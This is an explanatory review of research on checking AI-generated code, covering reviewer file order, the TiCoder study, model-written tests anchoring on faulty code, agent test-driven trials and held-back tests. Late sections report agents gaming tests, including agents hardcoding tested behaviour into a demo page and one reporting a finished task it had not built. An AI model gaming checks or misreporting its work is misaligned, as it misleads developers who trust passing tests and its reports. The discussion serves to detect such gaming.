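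One of the defects was in a function that calculates a discount. According to the comment above it, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. Of the 56 people who saw this file first, 34 found the defect, compared with 18 of the 50 who saw the file last. The other defect was a missing `break`, a command that would have stopped one case of the program from running on into the next. Of the 50 people who saw that file first, 26 found the defect, compared with 24 of the 56 who saw the file last. That difference could easily be due to chance.

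Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most did not think a file's position had affected whether they found either defect. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention declines during a review, or that earlier files use up working memory, which people need to keep track of what they are reading.

The same pattern appears in pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Fregnan and colleagues found that files nearer the top of the list received more review comments, even after adjusting for the size of the change and whether the file was a test. The correlation was weak (about -0.2), and comments are only a rough measure of how carefully someone has read a file.

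Limited attention could also explain why people who started with the tests found more test bugs but fewer maintainability issues in production code. Writing expectations before reading the code carries a similar risk, because a reviewer who spends twenty minutes on them may be more tired when she reaches the code. An experiment should therefore count all the defects she finds, including any that a reviewer who went straight to the code would have found.

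The discount defect also shows that reviewers can miss a defect even with the specification in view. The correct rule was in a comment just above the code, yet 54 of the 106 participants missed the defect. A reviewer who had used the rule to work out the expected discount for each level would have had a specific value to check for level 2.

Seeing an existing review comment does not always narrow a reviewer's search. Fregnan and colleagues describe another experiment by Spadini and others, in which participants saw a comment that pointed out a bug. The comment reminded them to look for a kind of bug they did not usually check for and, contrary to the researchers' expectation, did not make them miss more bugs of other kinds. The AI-written reviews in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, seemed to keep people near the lines they flagged, possibly because a full review can make the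 job look finished.

### How often reviewers start with the tests

In the survey by Spadini and colleagues, 5% of developers said they always read tests first and 13% said they almost always did, while 40% said they never or almost never did. Many said production code was more important, and some followed the order in their review tool. Six said they started with the tests only when they did not know the production code well.

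Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, examined the order of comments in the first round of review for 23,241 GitHub pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects. In 44.6% of these, the reviewer did not comment on the files in alphabetical order. Among the non-alphabetical reviews with comments on both tests and production code, 29% covered all the commented test files before any production file.

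The 29% excludes alphabetical reviews, so it is not the share of all reviews that start with tests. In alphabetical reviews, production code often comes first because test files tend to be near the end of the list. The figure is also based on the order of comments, and a reviewer may read the tests first without commenting on them.

*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reviewers in six large projects tended to comment on production code first. It also found that discussion of tests fell sharply after the projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests automatically. Reviewers may pay less attention to a test once they see that it passes, even though a passing test can check for the wrong result.

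### Test order and small steps in test-driven development

In test-driven development, developers write a test before each piece of code. They also work in smaller steps than in ordinary development, so comparing the two methods doesn't show whether the order alone matters. Small steps could reduce defects on their own, because a developer who runs a test every few minutes has only a few new lines to search when it fails.

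To separate the effect of small steps from the effect of writing tests first, researchers would need a third group that works in equally small steps but writes each test just after the code. If this group produced as few defects as the test-first group, the small steps would be the likelier explanation. If the test-first group produced fewer, that would suggest the order matters.

Researchers would also have to check whether developers follow the order they are assigned. In a large field study cited by Bouraffa and colleagues, Beller and others recorded developers' activity in their programming tools and found that none followed test-driven development continuously. If people in the test-first group often write code before tests, the experiment will underestimate any effect of order.

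Even a clear effect would apply only partly to AI-generated code, because in test-driven development the same person usually writes the test and the code. Writing a test first may help mainly by making the developer plan the code, and a developer who has an assistant write the code would lose some of that benefit.

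## Experiments on stating expectations about AI-generated code

The study that comes closest to testing whether it helps to state expectations first used TiCoder, a research tool that asks developers about tests before showing them any code. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) found that programmers picked out the correct AI-written function about twice as often when they first judged tests that the tool proposed. But TiCoder also removed some of the wrong functions for them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from judging the tests first.

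### How TiCoder works

1. The developer describes the function she wants in prose and gives its name and inputs.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate functions and a set of tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records the results.
4. It selects the test that best divides the candidates and asks the developer whether that test matches what she wants. She has not seen any of the code.
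5. She answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined". The last answer is for inputs that the function was never meant to handle, such as a negative number in a square-root function.
6. TiCoder removes every candidate that contradicts her answer.
7. It repeats the last three steps until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.
8. It shows her the remaining candidates, starting with those that pass the most tests, together with the tests she approved.

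For the withdrawal function, TiCoder might have the developer check whether `can_withdraw(100, -50) == True` is right. If the developer answers "fail", TiCoder discards every candidate that allows the withdrawal.

In one version of the tool, the user only accepts or rejects the output in the proposed test. In the other, the user can also give the correct output. For the user study, the researchers hid the model's output in this second version, so participants had to work out the correct output themselves. Their answers therefore counted as prior commitments, although the model still chose the inputs.

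### Choosing which test to ask about

TiCoder gives each test a score that depends on how evenly it divides the candidates. If P candidates pass the test and F candidates fail it, the score is:

s = min(P, F) / max(P, F)

A test that splits the candidates evenly scores 1 and removes half of them whether the developer answers "pass" or "fail". A test on which all the candidates agree scores 0. Candidates that crash on the input do not count.

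Fakhoury and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should accept a string only if it consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". The model has drafted three candidate functions and three tests. Candidate 1 wrongly allows the first run to start with a capital letter, candidate 2 wrongly allows extra runs, as in "aa_bb_cc", and candidate 3 is correct. Two of the tests expect the wrong result.

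| | Candidate 1 (wrong) | Candidate 2 (wrong) | Candidate 3 (correct) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (wrong) | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1/2 |
| Test 2 (wrong) | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1/2 |
| Test 3 (correct) | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |

Tests 1 and 2 have equal scores. If TiCoder asks about test 2 first, the developer's rejection removes both wrong candidates. If it asks about test 1 first, her rejection removes only candidate 1. Test 2 then splits the remaining two candidates evenly, so its score rises to 1, and rejecting it leaves the correct function. Test 3 expects the right result but cannot help her choose between the candidates.

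Before she answers any questions, ranking the candidates by the number of tests passed puts candidate 1 first and the correct candidate last. This happens because the model's wrong code passes its wrong tests, and her answers reverse the order.

A high score doesn't guarantee a useful question. For one benchmark problem, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Eight of 80 candidates passed it, 11 failed and 61 crashed, giving it a score of 8/11, or 0.73. But the function was not meant to handle empty lists, so the right answer was "undefined" and TiCoder could not remove any candidates.

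TiCoder's scoring also misses errors that all the model's candidates share, because it finds only the inputs on which they disagree. If every candidate for `can_withdraw` allows a withdrawal of minus 50, a test of that input scores 0, and the score gives no reason to ask the developer about it. A developer who writes her own list of cases can also include one that every candidate gets wrong.

### The user study

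Each of the 15 participants completed three tasks. They had to find a correct function for the underscore problem, one that returns the smallest number missing from a list, and one that returns the largest product of a rising run of numbers within a list. For each task, the researchers had prepared five candidates: four faulty functions written by GPT-3.5 and a correct reference solution.

Each participant used a different assistant for each task:

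- **No tests.** The assistant showed all five candidates in random order.
- **Judging a test.** The participant first judged two proposed tests, and the assistant removed the candidates that contradicted the answers.
- **Supplying the output.** The participant saw the inputs of the same two tests and gave the expected outputs. The assistant again removed candidates that contradicted them.

Participants then had to say whether any of the candidates was correct and, if so, which one. They had 15 minutes per task and could run the code but not edit it in the tool.

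| | No tests | Judging a test | Supplying the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Mental demand (0–20) | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Judging tests significantly improved correctness compared with having no tests (p = 0.001), but supplying outputs did not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced the cognitive load participants reported on a standard questionnaire (p = 0.007 and p = 0.012). Neither version significantly changed the time participants took or increased their confidence.

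These averages come from few uses. Each assistant should have been used 15 times, but the published averages, including those for time and confidence, fit 15, 13 and 17 uses better. If those counts are correct, participants were right in 6 of 15 cases without tests, 11 of 13 when they judged tests and 11 of 17 when they supplied outputs.

Some participants without TiCoder's tests wrote their own after seeing the code. In the underscore task, three participants without TiCoder's tests chose a wrong function. One ran no code, and the other two wrote tests but did not think of one that exposed the bug. In the product task, two people first guessed which function was correct and then tested only some of the candidates. Anchoring could explain this, but they may also have been saving time.

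The tests also helped people understand the task. Participants without them struggled to ask the researchers what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they came up with their own example. Those who had seen TiCoder's tests could refer to the examples in their questions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from understanding the requirement better, and a good example might help with that whether someone sees it before or after reading the code.

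*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) cites the rise from 40% to 84% as evidence that developers should check AI-generated code against formal statements of what they want. Lahiri, who also worked on the TiCoder study, describes its participants as 15 professional developers, but the original paper lists six who worked in industry and nine in academia.

### The smallest missing number

The missing-number task shows why judging an answer can be easier than supplying one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list of integers, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the correct answer is 0, but a person who overlooks "starting from 0" is likely to answer 3, the first gap inside the list.

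Everyone who saw the proposed test with the output 0 accepted it. When the assistant showed the same list without an output, half the participants answered 0 and half answered 3. If participants supplied outputs 17 times across three tasks, probably only three people answered 3, so the true error rate could be very different.

The displayed 0 may have prompted participants to reread the task and notice the words they had missed, or they may have accepted it just because it was displayed. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have had to show some participants the tempting wrong answer, 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that participants might not have caught that error.

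Participants did reject some wrong outputs. In the underscore task, both proposed tests had the wrong output. One gave True as the output for "Hello_world", which contains a capital letter. Everyone who judged these tests rejected them, while one of the five people who had to supply the output themselves wrongly answered True. But a capital letter is easy to spot in a task about lowercase letters, whereas an output of 3 for [1, 2, 4, 6] looks much more reasonable.

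A developer who supplies the expected output herself is not influenced by the model's answer, but she has to work out the result and may get it wrong. In the earlier formula for correlated errors, an output proposed by the model may lower her error rate, q, but raise the correlation, r, between her errors and the code's. The correlation matters because the same model writes the tests and the code. If the model overlooks "starting from 0" in both, a developer who accepts its test will keep the faulty functions and discard any correct ones.

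An incorrect expectation also does more harm in TiCoder than in an ordinary review, where the developer can investigate a failed test. When a participant answered 3, the tool removed the correct function for returning 0. The participant could then complete the task correctly only by saying that none of the remaining functions was right. The 0.64 may therefore underestimate how well people do when they supply outputs and can investigate disagreements. The researchers consider it essential that people can skip a question rather than guess.

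A tool could also ask for the developer's answer before showing her the model's. A developer who had entered 3 would then see the model's 0 and have a reason to reread the task. The study did not include this combination. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a 2025 review, suggests comparing targeted questions with approval of every test to see how many interruptions are worthwhile for the errors they prevent.

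Approving an expectation is harder when it covers more than one example. Lahiri describes a formal specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbids duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found this gap by testing whether the specification rejected wrong outputs. A developer can approve such a rule before seeing the code and still let a useless function through.

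### What else differed between the assistants

Participants who answered TiCoder's questions correctly were left with three or four candidate functions, while those without tests had five. A random choice would be right one time in three or four with TiCoder and one time in five without tests. This difference is too small to explain the rise from 0.40 to 0.84. But TiCoder's participants could also give each function more attention because they had fewer to read, and the tool may have removed some of the more convincing wrong ones.

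The conditions also favoured the tests, because the researchers chose tasks for which the model could write reasonable tests and made sure that these would expose one or two of the faulty functions. A developer who writes expectations for unseen code does not know whether they will expose any faults. Participants could also look at the tests and run them on the code while evaluating the candidates, so the tests may have helped after the code appeared as well as before.

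The study shows that the combination of proposed tests, early answers and automatic removal helped on these tasks, but it does not show what answering early contributed. No group answered the same questions after reading the candidates, and no group had the tool remove the same wrong functions without asking any questions.

The task differs from most current code review. Participants chose between five short functions, much as a developer might choose from autocomplete suggestions, whereas a reviewer of an agent's pull request usually has one large change and has to decide what is wrong with it. The reviewer may be able to say what a function should return for a list of four numbers, but expected results are harder to state when they depend on a database or several interacting programs.

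### Results with a simulated user

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder without human participants, on two collections of short Python problems called MBPP and HumanEval. They used a hidden reference solution to answer the tool's questions, then measured how often the top-ranked function was correct.

On MBPP, the first function GPT-4-32k produced was correct 67.1% of the time. After a simulated user answered one question about whether a test was right, accuracy rose to 81.6%, and after five questions it was 83.7%. When the user also corrected wrong outputs, accuracy was 84.8% after one question and 85.8% after five. Much of the gain came from the first question because the model's 100 drafts often included a correct function, and one good test was enough to rank it first.

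The paper's abstract reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five questions. The gains in its results table average about 33.5 points across seven models and both collections when the simulated user corrects outputs. The older and smaller models gained the most.

These gains are in automatic code selection and cannot be added to the user study's results. The researchers describe them as an upper bound because the simulated user is a reference solution, which is free of human errors caused by misreading or fatigue. Correcting outputs always helped the simulated user more than only accepting or rejecting them, because a correct output rules out more wrong functions than a rejection does. In the human study, however, people who supplied outputs did worse on average than those who judged tests, although the paper does not report a significant difference.

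### The CURRANTE plan

The plan for the CURRANTE experiment is a registered report, meaning peer reviewers assessed it before data collection began. The researchers do not appear to have published results as of October 2026.

Rosa and colleagues plan to give each participant one of three medium-difficulty programming problems, with a prepared specification that the participant can edit. Each session will last about 30 to 45 minutes, and participants will work without web search or other tools.

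The only planned difference between participants is the problem they receive, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of refining the tests before seeing the function. That would require a second group that sees the function first.

The main measure of correctness would also need care in such a comparison, because CURRANTE counts a function as successful if it passes all the tests in the participant's own suite. A participant can therefore make success more likely by deleting a difficult test, without improving the code. The researchers also plan to measure how much of the code the tests run and how much the tests differ from one another, but a varied suite can still contain wrong expected results. Independent tests that participants could not see or edit would better measure whether the function was correct.

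The planned logs record each change to a test and each time the participant views the function. Researchers could still use them to check whether tests written or changed after the first view match errors in the code more often than earlier tests do. This would show only a correlation, because people will usually return to the tests when something has failed.

### Studies that come close to varying the order

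No published experiment appears to have had some people write their expectations before seeing AI-generated code and others afterwards, then counted the defects each group found. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) varies this order, but only for tests that a model writes without human approval.

The closest comparison involving people comes from teaching. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of having 42 programming students learn from AI-written solutions. In one, the students explained what the next step should be before the tool revealed each line. In another, they saw the whole program first, then predicted the values of its variables and explained what parts of it did. In the third, they received the code and an explanation, with no required exercise.

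The students later completed similar programs without AI. Their scores averaged 55.0% after the exercise before the code, 64.3% after the one afterwards, and 57.6% without an exercise. The differences were not significant. The exercise before the code took about 14 minutes and the one afterwards about 21, compared with 8 minutes without an exercise.

Answering before the code appeared may have made students better judges of their own ability. Their confidence correlated with their later scores at 0.26, compared with 0.15 for students who did the exercise after the code appeared and 0.16 for those who did no exercise. But all three correlations are weak, and the paper reports no test of whether they differ. Reviewers who judge their ability better might know when to ask for help, but the experiment did not measure this.

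The study provides little evidence about finding defects because the researchers assumed that the AI's code was correct. The two exercises also differed in task as well as timing, since one asked students to plan and the other to trace a program. Even in the exercise that came first, the questions were based on the AI's solution, and students had seen some of its lines before the later questions. In an earlier version of this exercise, one student felt they were "constantly guessing what the AI was doing." An expectation formed this way is not independent of the code, even if the student states it before seeing the next line.

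In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), 32 beginners each worked on five problems with AI-generated code. For three inputs per problem, they predicted both the output that the problem required and the output that the code would produce. They saw the problem and the code together, so this study also did not vary whether participants stated their expectations before or after seeing the code. Researchers could adapt it by asking half the participants for the required outputs before showing them the code.

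A newer study, *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), tested early decisions on a larger programming task. Fourteen programmers added features to an existing project with two AI tools, Aporia and an ordinary planning agent. Before changing the project, Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about how the feature should behave. It records the answers in a list that the programmer can edit, and turns each answer into a set of tests.

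In the paper's example, a programmer is building a website for reviewing conference papers. Aporia prompts him to decide whether authors should be prevented from seeing who reviewed their work. He remembers that reviewers should not see the authors' names either, and adds this to his answer. If this decision had been part of a long plan, he could easily have accepted it without noticing what was missing. Aporia shows arguments for both "yes" and "no", which puts less pressure on him than recommending one answer would. He can also add decisions of his own.

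Participants' understanding of the program matched the actual code more closely when they used Aporia than when they used the planning agent. This could help a reviewer notice an unwanted behaviour, but a person can understand what a program does and still not realise that it is wrong. Aporia also differed from the planning agent in its questions, its list of decisions and its tests, so we cannot attribute the result to making decisions early. Kasibatla and colleagues also found that programmers needed ways to revisit decisions after development had started.

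*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) goes further than these experiments in its practical advice. As one way to reduce overreliance, it lists requiring reviewers to give their own answer before they see the agent's, and it cites the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. It also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to satisfy such a step with meaningless text. A single 45-minute session like TiCoder's would probably end before that habit developed.

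## Tests written by the assistant and tests shown to it

Aporia turns a programmer's decisions into tests, but many coding agents write tests that aren't based on anyone's decisions. This saves the developer work, but the code and the expected results may contain the same mistake. A developer who writes her own tests can show them to the assistant, which will probably improve its code, or keep some of them back to judge the result.

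### When the tests come after the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had language models write tests for faulty programs and measured how many of the faults the tests detected. They used three collections of Python tasks: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that use 139 software libraries). Each task comes with a description, a correct reference program and a set of reference tests.

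The researchers selected the faulty programs in four steps:

1. Five models each wrote ten programs per task from the description.
2. The researchers ran the reference tests and kept the programs that gave a wrong output on at least one of them. They left out programs that crashed.
3. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, because those faults would be easy to find.
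4. For each task, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest tests.

The remaining programs passed at least half of their reference tests, so a reviewer could easily take them for correct ones.

In the researchers' test-driven workflow, a model wrote tests in a new session with only the task description. In the agentic workflow, the session began with a request for the code. The researchers inserted the faulty program as the model's answer and then asked for tests. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code.

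The researchers also gave models the description and the faulty code together in a new session. The table shows how many percentage points each model's fault detection fell compared with when it had only the description.

| Model | Description and faulty code in a new session | Faulty code earlier in the same session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
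| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Mean | 13.2 | 12.7 |

The paper gives the average for the last column as 11.7, but the column's five figures average 12.7. The direction of the effect is still clear, because every model did worse when shown the code and all the differences were statistically significant.

The losses in the two columns are similar, so the harm seems to come from having the code in the session, whether or not the model has just been asked to write it. A developer who already has the code could therefore ask for tests in a new session that contains only the description. She would have to keep the assistant from opening the code, which an agent with access to the project can normally do.

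Models given both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than models given the code alone, which was not a significant difference. The researchers also tried having the models summarise the code first, reason step by step about the expected behaviour (chain-of-thought prompting), or question and correct their own draft tests. None of these methods helped, and with each one the models still detected about 13 to 16 percentage points fewer faults than they did from the description alone.

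### Reaching a fault without detecting it

A test can run the faulty part of a program and still pass. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the reference program give different outputs. It detects the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference program.

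Suppose an assistant has written the faulty `can_withdraw` and then writes this test:

```python
assert can_withdraw(100, -50) == True
```

The input triggers the fault, but the test expects the wrong answer, so the fault goes undetected.

This seems to be what happened in the experiment. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. Models that had seen the code were at least as good at reaching the faults, but more often wrote an expected result that did not expose those faults.

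Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions and 7,789 when it saw the code and questioned its own drafts, yet the larger set detected fewer faults. In both workflows, the tests ran between 95% and 99% of the lines of code on average. A developer therefore learns little from a long list of passing tests and 98% coverage about whether the expected results are right.

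The researchers suggest that the quality of the expected results explains the difference, although they did not check this directly. One likely reason is that language models produce each piece of text from the text before it, so a mistake in the code can carry over into the tests. The effect resembles anchoring in people, but its size in models is not evidence of its size in human reviewers.

Even the tests written from the description missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers deliberately chose faults that are hard to find, and most of the models they used were small and inexpensive. Larger models may detect more faults, but the experiment does not show whether the gap between the two workflows would shrink.

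The advantage persisted when the researchers replaced the MBPP descriptions with three vaguer versions. Tests written from those descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the description and the code together.

### How many of the tests are wrong

The experiment used the reference programs to separate good tests from bad ones. A developer has no reference program, so she also faces tests that fail because their expected result is wrong. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured how common such tests are. They had 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, write tests for problems from the HumanEval, MBPP and APPS collections. A test counted as correct if the reference program passed it.

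| What the model received | Correct tests | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72% | 69% |
| Description and faulty program | 47% | 63% |
| Faulty program only | 47% | 42% |
| Description and correct program | 74% | 78% |

These are averages over the three collections, and the last column counts only faults that a correct test detected. Showing the assistant the faulty program reduced the share of correct tests from 72% to 47%, but detection fell by only about 6 points. A set of tests can detect a fault even if half of them are wrong, because one correct test is enough. The developer still has to work out which tests are wrong. When the assistant saw only the description, more than a quarter of its tests were wrong, even though the problems were short and self-contained.

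When GPT-4 had the description and the faulty program on HumanEval, 98% of its incorrect tests had a wrong expected result and 2% had an invalid input. This supports the explanation Konstantinou and colleagues suggest for their own results.

The two studies differ on how much a description helps when the faulty code is also shown. Adding one raised detection by 21 points in Huang and colleagues' study, but by only 1.9 points in Konstantinou and colleagues' study. The types of fault may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues picked faulty programs at random, so many were probably easy to expose. When a fault shows up on only a few inputs, one wrong expected result may be enough to hide it. The models also differed, so this is only a guess.

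Huang and colleagues also tried real projects, with less success. They started with 993 tasks and kept the 41 for which the models produced any correct tests. The models detected 13.5% of the bugs when shown correct code and 7.1% when shown faulty code. These figures count only test sets in which every test was correct. If one correct test is enough, the gap is smaller, at 35.3% and 31.0%. Neither comparison included tests written from a description alone.

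In this study, seeing faulty code from elsewhere lowered a model's share of correct tests by 17.1 points compared with seeing correct code, while seeing its own faulty code lowered it by 8.5. A second model asked to test the first one's code is therefore more useful if it does not see that code. In AgentCoder, which *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites as an example of separating writing code from writing tests, a separate agent writes tests from the task description.

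### Blind spots that remain without the code

A model that never sees the code can still misunderstand the task in the same way as the model that wrote it. For *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 programming contest problems and an average of about 37 incorrect human submissions per problem. Three models each wrote 50 tests per problem from the description. After the researchers removed the many tests with wrong expected results, the remaining tests often detected fewer than 60% of the incorrect programs, and they caught every incorrect program on fewer than 10% of the problems.

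Programs written by the models did much better on the models' own tests than on the official contest tests. Errors in model-written programs were also similar to one another, while human errors were more varied. Tests built from model output therefore tended to miss the kinds of bugs that people write.

For a developer who reviews only AI-generated code, tests that miss human-style bugs are a smaller concern than the similarity between models' errors. Tests from a second model may overlook the same cases as the code, even if that model sees only the description.

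Adding more tests of the same kind has a limited effect. If two tests tend to catch the same faults, the second adds little. The paper expresses this with an effective number of tests. For n tests whose detections have an average correlation of ρ, it is approximately:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each test has probability p of exposing a fault, the chance that at least one exposes it is at most about 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and the chance of detection levels off.

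In an invented example, each test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault and the correlation is 0.1. A hundred tests are then equivalent to about nine independent ones and would expose the fault about 62% of the time. An unlimited number would raise this only to about 65%, whereas a hundred independent tests would almost certainly expose the fault. The researchers derived the formula for random inputs with correct expected results, and detection levelled off in this way in their experiments.

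A developer might therefore gain more from a few cases of a different kind than from another hundred generated ones, though the benefit depends on what she adds. When the researchers gave the models simple hints from human solutions, such as boundary values, the share of problems where the tests caught every wrong program rose only from 11.3% to 15.1%.

### Watching a test fail

The software developer Mark Seemann argued on the ploeh blog in January 2026 that tests work best when developers have seen them fail. A test for a feature that does not exist yet should fail, and if it passes, something is wrong with the test. Seeing the failure is like a small experiment. It does not prove that the test is right, but it gives the developer more reason to trust it.

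A developer who asks an assistant to write tests for finished code usually sees them pass straight away, so she has no evidence that they can fail. Seemann calls this "tests as ceremony". He accepts that reading the tests can catch obvious mistakes, but doubts that people who already find testing a chore will read them carefully.

Seemann suggests a few ways to restore the missing evidence. The developer can break the code on purpose, check that the test fails, and then undo the change. She can have the assistant write one test at a time, review it and see it fail before asking for the code, then check that the assistant did not alter the test to make it pass. Or she can write the tests herself and leave only the code to the assistant. Seemann considers this last option sound but probably unrealistic, because most people dislike writing tests.

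Breaking the code does expose tests that cannot fail, such as this one:

```python
assert can_withdraw(100, -50) == can_withdraw(100, -50)
```

Seeing a test fail is less useful for catching a wrong expected result. The earlier test, for example, expects True for a withdrawal of minus 50. It fails if the developer runs it before the function exists, and it fails again if she later changes the function to always return False. Despite both failures, the test still passes when the function has the defect.

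The reason a test fails matters as much as the failure itself. A test may fail because it does not compile, because of a problem with the computer's setup, or because it exposes the reported defect, and a tool may show all three in red. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction.

### Agents that write their own tests first

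Some developers tell an agent to follow test-driven development without anyone checking its tests along the way. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article in a martinfowler.com series by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports a small trial of this in 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to a small, a medium and a larger task, all new programs. There were five batches, three for the medium task and one for each of the others. Each batch had two solutions by an agent with test-driven instructions and two by an agent without them. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without knowing how Sonnet had produced them.

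The test-driven solutions were no better overall, and Opus more often ranked the others slightly higher. The test-driven agents also used 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The difference in price was smaller, because much of the total came from rereading earlier text, which is cheaper.

Tests written first still contained mistakes. In the medium task, which was to turn lines of data into a report, one test-driven solution added headcounts to dollar amounts in the total, according to Opus. A test in that solution expected the wrong total. Other tests in the trial, though also written first, ran the program to get the expected answer and then compared the program's output with it, so the expected answer was not independent of the program.

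All three medium batches used the same two solutions by the agent without test-driven instructions, so the trial was even smaller than it looks. Opus ranked one of these solutions above the other in the first batch and below it in the next two, so small differences in its rankings mean little. The trial also relied on a model's own criteria for quality. The author calls the work exploratory, but has stopped telling agents to write tests first until better evidence appears.

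*TDAD* (2026) provides some support for this decision. On 100 tasks from real projects, an agent using Qwen3-Coder 30B broke 6.08% of the tests that had passed before its change. The rate fell to 1.82% when a tool gave the agent a list of existing tests its change might affect, but rose to 9.94% when the agent had only general instructions to write tests first.

Other results are more favourable. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports that a test-driven process improved the accuracy of generated web applications by up to 23.7 percentage points, to 91.5%. Qwen3.5, a weaker model, gave unreliable feedback when it tested its own applications. The researchers suspected that this testing was limiting its results, so they had a stronger model test the applications that Qwen3.5 wrote.

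In all these setups, the agent works without a person stating the expected result of each test. The setups therefore cannot show what happens when a developer writes the tests or approves each proposed test before the agent continues.

### Showing the developer's tests to the assistant

When a developer has written tests, the easiest way to use them is to give them to the assistant. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model receives the tests and a task description, then writes the code. A program runs the tests and returns any failures to the model, which tries again until the code passes or the attempts run out.

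Early studies found that showing tests to the model was useful. TGen, by Mathews and Nagappan (2024), compared code that a model wrote without tests, code it wrote after being shown tests, and code it repaired after seeing which tests failed. According to the summary in *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (2025), including tests led to more correct solutions on standard problems. Liang and colleagues point out that such a gain need not come from writing the tests first. The tests also give the model more information about the task. For example, a test that checks that the code refuses a withdrawal of minus 50 gives the model a condition that the prompt may have left out.

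*LLM4TDD* (2023) describes a developer giving ChatGPT one test at a time for problems on LeetCode, a website for programming practice. On eight problems, the resulting code failed LeetCode's own tests. For five of these, ChatGPT got stuck repeating the same code. For the other three, the code passed every test the researchers had written, so those tests did not reveal the errors.

Newer systems are very good at passing human-written tests. *TDFlow* (2025) reports that its system passed them for 88.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite and 94.3% in SWE-bench Verified, two collections of real repair tasks. The researchers inspected all 800 runs and found only seven in which the system had gamed the tests. They conclude that writing good tests is now the main obstacle. A developer's tests are therefore more valuable, but an assistant will often produce code that passes them even if they don't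 cover everything she wants.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) shows both a benefit and a drawback of giving an assistant access to tests. The researchers asked two agents to take a data table written in one web framework and rebuild it in another as a library of reusable parts. They checked the table's behaviour with 222 tests, which ran on a demonstration page that used the library. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but could not read the test code.

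Without access to the tests, the agents produced real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access, they passed 221 or 222 in every run but one, in which the agent never ran the tests and scored 161. But in seven of the 12 runs, the agents had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, leaving the corresponding parts of the library unused or missing. In one of these runs, the agent produced no library but reported that it had completed the task.

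The tests were accurate, and the instructions had called for reusable parts. In some runs the prompt had also described the tests as a development aid and not the goal. The experiment shows that an assistant can pass every test a developer gives it and still not deliver what she asked for, but with only 18 runs on one task, it cannot show how often this happens elsewhere.

### Keeping some tests back

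A **held-back test** is one that the assistant cannot see while it writes the code. The bank developer's five expectations, for withdrawals of 30, 100, 101, 0 and minus 50, all assume a balance of 100. If she shows them to the assistant, it could return this:

```python
def can_withdraw(balance, amount):
    return 0 < amount <= 100
```

The function passes all five tests but ignores the balance. If she has held back a test with a balance of 20 and an amount of 50, the function will fail it. The assistant may not have been trying to game the tests, since a careless generalisation from the examples would produce the same code.

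*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used held-back tests to check agents on 30 large tasks, such as building a database. The visible tests covered individual features, while the held-back ones combined them, as real users would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-back ones. The gap tended to be smaller for stronger models and larger for bigger programs, although program size explained only part of the variation.

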